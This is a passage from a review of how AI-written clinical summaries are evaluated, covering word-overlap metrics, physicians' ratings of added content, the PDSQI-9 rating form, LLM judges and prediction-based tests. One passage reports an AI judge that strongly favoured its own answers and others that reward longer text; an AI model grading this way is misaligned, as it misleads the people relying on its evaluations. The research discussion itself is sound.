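Van Veen and colleagues also compared the eight models in pairs, counting how often one model's summary outscored the other's on the same source text. GPT-4 generally won, but FLAN-T5, a much smaller model, was more competitive on BLEU than on metrics of meaning or medical concepts. They suggest that models of FLAN-T5's type are better at matching the reference's choice of words than its meaning. The physicians read only GPT-4's summaries, so nobody knows whether their judgments of FLAN-T5 would have matched its BLEU scores.

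The study is often cited for its weak correlations, of about 0.2, between metrics and readers' preferences. These correlations do not show that the metrics penalised useful additions, because the researchers correlated each metric with the size of a reader's preference, ignoring whether the reader preferred the model's summary or the expert's. They reasoned that a metric measures how similar two summaries are, so identical summaries should get the highest metric score and a preference of zero.

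Suppose one model summary adds an important diagnosis, and the reader strongly prefers it to the expert's version. Another adds three lines of trivia, and the reader strongly prefers the expert's version. Both pairs have the same |*d*|, and if the additions are equally long, they may also have the same ROUGE score. The correlation would be the same whether every reader had loved the additions or every reader had hated them.

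For the same reason, the data do not support the study's advice to prefer word-overlap metrics for measuring completeness when human evaluation isn't feasible. BLEU correlated most strongly with the completeness question, but this means only that BLEU was lower when readers saw a larger difference in completeness, whichever summary was more complete. A test of the penalty would keep the sign of *d* and check whether summaries with more supported additions had lower metric scores but better reader ratings.

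### When readers object to extra content

Radiology was the only task in which the physicians did not prefer the model's summaries for conciseness. Van Veen and colleagues suspect that the prompt was the cause, because it set a numerical limit for the other two tasks but not for radiology impressions. If so, the model, without a firm limit, included things that radiologists considered unimportant, and penalising those additions would have been fair.

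Readers objected much more strongly in a British study. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven GPs wrote 70 simulated patient records. Another GP and GPT-4 each summarised every record in about 100 words for a clinician to read before seeing the patient. Three other GPs then rated each summary with the full record available. They agreed that the summary had no superfluous information in 91.9% of ratings of the GPs' summaries, but only 40.5% of ratings of GPT-4's. They also rated GPT-4's summaries as less likely than the GPs' to omit important information.

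The GPs' summaries scored slightly higher overall (7.39 against 7.00 out of 10). But the raters were more likely to call GPT-4's summaries useful to other clinicians and to accept them without edits, so they evidently found the extra material tolerable. The raters were not told who wrote each summary, but they guessed correctly about 90% of the time, so their attitudes to AI may have affected the scores.

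*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern. Eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital, working in pairs, rated 292 discharge summaries by doctors and 292 by GPT-4o for the same patients, without knowing which was which. The prompt instructed GPT-4o to leave out routine details and avoid unsupported inferences.

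| | Shemtob and colleagues | Mehri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Summary before a GP consultation | Hospital discharge summary |
| Rated as more complete | Model | Doctor |
| Rated as more concise | Doctor | Model |
| Overall score, model against doctor | 7.00 and 7.39 out of 10 | 14 and 14 out of 15 |

The totals in the Dutch study are equal because it adds the scores for completeness, correctness and conciseness, which assumes that a point of brevity makes up for a point of missing content. The clinicians' answers about trust suggest that it doesn't. Both reviewers said they would trust the doctor's summary for routine use in 95.5% of cases, but the model's in only 85.3%. The missing content may explain the gap, though the reviewers judged trust without a rubric and could have had other reasons.

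Specialists also value focus when they summarise research for one another. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), reviewers scored conciseness by starting from ten points and deducting one for each flaw, such as unnecessary or repeated information. Experts' summaries and those by Anthropic's Sonnet both averaged 9.52, ahead of GPT-4o (8.76) and Llama 3.1 (8.48). When reviewers explained why they thought an expert had written a summary, they most often mentioned its focus.

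Readers can also wrongly penalise a summary for differing from the reference, as reference-based metrics do. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, showed 15 surgeons ten machine-written summaries beside the doctors' notes. The surgeons gave 35 correctness ratings of 1 or 2 out of 5, 26 of them in cases where they suspected an error in counting the days since the operation. A check against the patients' records found no such errors in the machine's summaries but found them in four of the doctors' ten notes. The surgeons probably assumed the doctors' notes were correct and marked down true statements that disagreed with them. A study that asks readers about additions should therefore give them the source records.

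### The cost of longer notes

One argument for brevity is how much clinicians already have to read. One in five patients arrives at hospital with a record about as long as *Moby-Dick* (206,000 words), which takes nearly 14 hours to read at 250 words a minute. *Call me Dr Ishmael*, a study of emergency department records, found that the number of notes available to physicians had risen significantly over a decade. Emergency physicians often see three or more new patients an hour, which leaves about 20 minutes to examine each patient, handle tests and read the record.

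By this standard, one added sentence takes little time to read. The 11 words about the patient's potassium take about three seconds. In the FairSumEval audit, Llama's discharge summaries had about 18 supported additions each. If all were that long, they would take 48 seconds to read, or 4% of the emergency physician's 20 minutes. A warning about a dangerous drug would justify that time, but 18 normal observations would not.

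Added content can also burden readers repeatedly, because clinicians copy text from one note to the next. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* reports that notes by resident doctors in one intensive care unit had reached a median of 10,690 characters, or three and a half single-spaced pages per patient per day. Longer notes contained a larger share of copied text but did not contain more errors overall. However, notes with more copied text had more errors of timing, such as presenting an old problem as current (correlation 0.22). For example, "Potassium low, on supplements" might be true when added on day three but out of date when copied into the note for day six.

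AI scribes may save time for the doctor who approves a note but give each later reader more to get through. *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, cites several studies in which clinicians spent less time on their notes but the notes got longer. In *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, clinicians blamed bloated records, more errors and burnout on the habit of treating notes as a patient's "Wikipedia".

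These studies are good evidence that clinicians have too much to read, but weaker evidence that extra sentences in a short summary make them miss something important, because they did not test that. To test it directly, researchers could give clinicians summaries with and without supported additions, then measure how long they took and whether they found the fact they needed.

### Rating relevance separately from accuracy

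A rating form can only show whether readers want an addition if it rates relevance and truth separately. Older forms do this to some extent. The PDQI-9, which CHAI recommends, has separate items for whether a note is accurate, thorough, useful and succinct, but it was designed for doctors' notes. Croxford and colleagues explain in their 2024 review that the Revised-IDEA checks for a minimum number of objective findings, so extra findings can only help a note's score. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* uses a version of the PDQI-9 with an added item for hallucinations.

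*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) introduces the PDSQI-9, the most thorough attempt to adapt the PDQI-9 to language models. Nine physicians, developers and data scientists agreed on its items over three rounds. Raters score most items from 1 to 5 against written descriptions, and four of these items directly concern added content.

| Item | What earns a 5 | What an addition can do |
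|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Every statement can be traced to the notes | Lower the score if unsupported |
| Thorough | No pertinent or potentially pertinent omissions | Prevent a deduction |
| Useful | Nothing irrelevant, with the right level of detail for the reader | Lower the score if irrelevant |
| Succinct | The fewest words possible, with no repetition | Lower the score if wordy or repeated |

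The other five items cover citations, organisation, clarity, synthesis and stigmatising language. The form involves no comparison with a reference summary, so a summary does not lose marks for including a fact that another doctor left out. Relevance also depends on who will read the summary. For example, a consultant's recommendation for a bone-density scan is needed by a family doctor who must arrange it. If the consultant has already ordered the scan, the same information counts as only potentially pertinent.

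Inferred additions are harder to rate. The guidance for "synthesized" gives an example of a good summary, which turns a high blood-sugar result, a metformin prescription and a poor diet into "poorly controlled diabetes due to suboptimal adherence". The notes do not state that cause, so a strict rater could mark the same phrase down under "accurate". The developers asked raters whether each of 117 summaries had presented an opportunity for this kind of synthesis, and the raters were unanimous on only 8.5% of them. GPs also had trouble agreeing about inferred statements in consultation notes.

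In a test of the form, seven physicians completed 779 evaluations of 200 summaries by GPT-4o and two weaker models. The researchers had told the models to include errors in many of the summaries, and scores on the form reliably separated the worst from the best. The researchers also looked for groups of items whose scores rose and fell together. "Accurate" formed a group almost by itself, which supports rating accuracy separately. "Useful" belonged partly with "succinct" and "organized" and partly with "thorough", so the physicians seem to have valued both brevity and coverage when judging whether a summary was useful.

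The paper reports high agreement between raters, with an overall intraclass correlation of 0.867 (1 is perfect). But this figure describes the average of several raters' scores, which is steadier than one person's. If *R* is the reliability of an average over *k* raters, the reliability of a single rater is

$$r = \frac{R}{k - (k-1)R}$$

The table applies this formula to the item scores, which are based on five raters. The last column gives the number of raters needed for their average score to have a reliability of 0.8.

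| Item | Average of five raters | One rater | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succinct | 0.91 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Thorough | 0.79 | 0.43 | 6 |
| Accurate | 0.79 | 0.43 | 6 |
| Useful | 0.75 | 0.38 | 7 |

Physicians largely agree on whether a summary is wordy, but much less on whether its content is relevant. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, shows the same gap (0.66 for "succinct" and 0.35 for "useful"). A study with one or two raters can therefore show whether a model writes concisely, but not whether its additions are relevant. Each evaluation took about ten minutes, so seven raters would together spend more than an hour on every summary.

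Some of the disagreement is probably legitimate. Van Veen and colleagues point out that a gastroenterologist, a radiologist and an oncologist may want different summaries of the same patient with cancer that has spread to the liver. *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries* addresses this by basing its criteria on what matters to the people who receive the summaries. It reduces 43 such criteria to a 12-item form, which five physicians have tried on 20 summaries.

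### Language models as judges of relevance

In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) had several LLMs complete the same form, the PDSQI-9, using the patient's notes, the summary and the intended reader's specialty. On 40 test summaries, the scores from the best judge, o3-mini, had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the physicians' scores. O3-mini took 22 seconds and cost about five cents per summary, compared with ten minutes and an estimated $50 for a physician.

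That correlation covers all the items together, including easier ones such as whether the summary has citations, so a judge could do well overall and still be poor at relevance. o3-mini also tended to give the same score as the physicians or one point more. On the "useful" item, one point separates a summary with the wrong level of detail for the reader (3) from one that adds nothing irrelevant (4), so a lenient judge would miss some of the padding that the item is supposed to catch.

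Later work supports checking each item separately. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five LLM judges with clinicians. Even the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of the eleven criteria, and combining several judges into a jury helped little. The paper recommends validating a judge against physicians on each criterion, because a judge that agrees with them about completeness may still disagree on other criteria.

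Agreement rates can also mislead. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median agreement of 83% between judges and experts across the 13 studies that reported it. In one study it cites, raw agreement was 80% but Cohen's kappa was 0.59, which implies that the judge and the experts would have agreed about 51% of the time by chance. The problem would be worse for additions if most of them were relevant. If clinicians accepted nine additions in ten, a judge that accepted everything would agree with them 90% of the time without detecting any padding.

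Newer models' judgements do not necessarily match clinicians' preferences. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists compared AI tools' answers to clinical questions, and three leading models made the same comparisons. On a scale where 1 is an identical ranking and 0 is no relation, agreement with the specialists averaged 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. The models had no detailed rubric and were not rating summaries, so they might agree more closely with clinicians when using the PDSQI-9.

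Judges may also reward length. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a 2023 study of chatbots that found a bias towards wordy answers and a 2025 study that found none. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, the judge's helpfulness scores correlated more strongly with its completeness scores (0.61) than with its faithfulness scores (0.34), and it tended to rate longer summaries as more useful. Those summaries may have been more useful, but the judges of scientific summaries also tended to raise their informativeness ratings as the summaries filled up with sentences from unrelated papers. If such a judge replaced ROUGE, which penalises all additions, it could reward additions whether or not they were relevant.

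### Testing usefulness with a prediction

Another approach is to test whether a summary still works for a specific task. In *DistillNote*, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) shortened 64,734 hospital admission notes in three ways, then trained language models to tell from each version whether the patient had heart failure. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it.

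| Version | Average words | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full note | 412 | 0.939 |
| Summary written in one step | 262 | 0.927 |
| Summary in four sections | 195 | 0.921 |
| Condensed version of the four sections | 87 | 0.900 |

Cutting four-fifths of the text lowered the AUROC by only 0.04, so most of the deleted words were not needed for this task, which supports the case for brevity. The loss was larger on a measure more sensitive to false alarms, where the average fell from 0.85 to 0.78. (The paper describes the shortest summaries as about one-twentieth the length of the notes, but the word counts imply one-fifth.)

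Two clinicians also compared the summaries for relevance and chose the one-step version over the shortest in nine of 12 comparisons. Random choices would favour the one-step version at least nine times about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that readers wanted more than the minimum. The clinicians' preferences had a correlation of 0.67 with an LLM judge's scores.

A prediction test is objective, but it covers only the task that the researchers choose. The GP might need the potassium result even if it does nothing to identify heart failure. The notes also included the patient's medical history and medication, so a summary might pass by keeping one revealing phrase. And because a computer model does the reading, the test can miss the effect of padding on a human reader, who may get tired or skip a paragraph.

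However, the method could be adapted to test additions. Researchers could train one model on clinicians' summaries and another on the same summaries plus the supported additions. If the second model predicted readmissions or drug reactions better, the additions would contain useful information that the clinicians had left out.

### Scoring one addition

The PDSQI-9 can be used to score a single sentence. Suppose the draft summary for the patient with pneumonia would score 5 on every item, setting aside the sentence "potassium fell to 2.9 on day three and recovered with supplements". An evaluator needs to ask whether the record supports that sentence, whether it is relevant to this reader, and whether leaving it out could cause harm. The form's test for harm is whether the information would prompt the reader to act, now or later.

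The table applies the form's descriptions to four situations.

| Situation | Supported | Relevant | Harmful if left out | Score with the sentence | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP; patient goes home on a diuretic | Yes | Yes | Yes | All 5 | Thorough falls to 3 |
| GP; no diuretic, potassium normal since | Yes | Possibly | Unlikely | Useful falls to 4 | Thorough falls to 4 |
| Radiologist reading the follow-up X-ray | Yes | No | No | Useful falls to 3 or lower | All 5 |
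| GP; the laboratory recorded 3.9, not 2.9 | No | Would be if true | No | Accurate falls to 2 | All 5 |

In the first situation, the GP may need to check the patient's potassium because many diuretics lower it, so the model should get credit for the sentence even if the hospital doctor forgot to include it. For the radiologist, the same true sentence is clutter and should be penalised. In the last situation, the sentence would look highly relevant to a reader without the laboratory results, so the evaluator should check whether it is supported before judging its relevance. ROUGE-1 would give the draft the same score in all four situations.

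In the second situation, the summary loses one point whether or not it includes the sentence, so the form doesn't favour either version. A hospital would have to decide whether its GPs would rather read a little too much or too little.

Van Veen and colleagues tried to measure harm directly by asking physicians what could happen if a clinician used the worse summary in each of 71 pairs where readers had found one summary less complete or less correct. Counting the remaining pairs as harmless, they put the likelihood of harm at 14% for the experts' summaries and 12% for the model's. The question covered both missing and false facts, so the figures don't separate the harm from omissions. To isolate it, an evaluator could ask the same question about two versions of a summary that differ only in whether they include the potassium sentence.
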